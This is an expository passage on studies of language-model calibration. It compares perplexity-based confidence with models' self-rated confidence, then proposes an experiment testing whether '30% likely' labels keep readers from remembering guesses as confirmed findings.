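Luo and colleagues calculated the models' confidence from perplexities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Luo and colleagues had already suspected that asking would be less reliable. A model may therefore contain the information needed for a good label but be unable to report it, which is little help to someone using a chatbot. Sehwag and colleagues also found that models did better on the questions that human experts had rated as predictable. For now, an expert may be better than the model at labelling the model's guesses, though this takes the expert's time.

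An accurate label must also change what readers believe, which none of these studies tested. An experimenter could give people a mix of established findings and guesses marked "30% likely", then ask them a week later which statements scientists had confirmed. If many people remembered the guesses as findings, labelling would not adequately answer the objection, however well calibrated the probabilities were.
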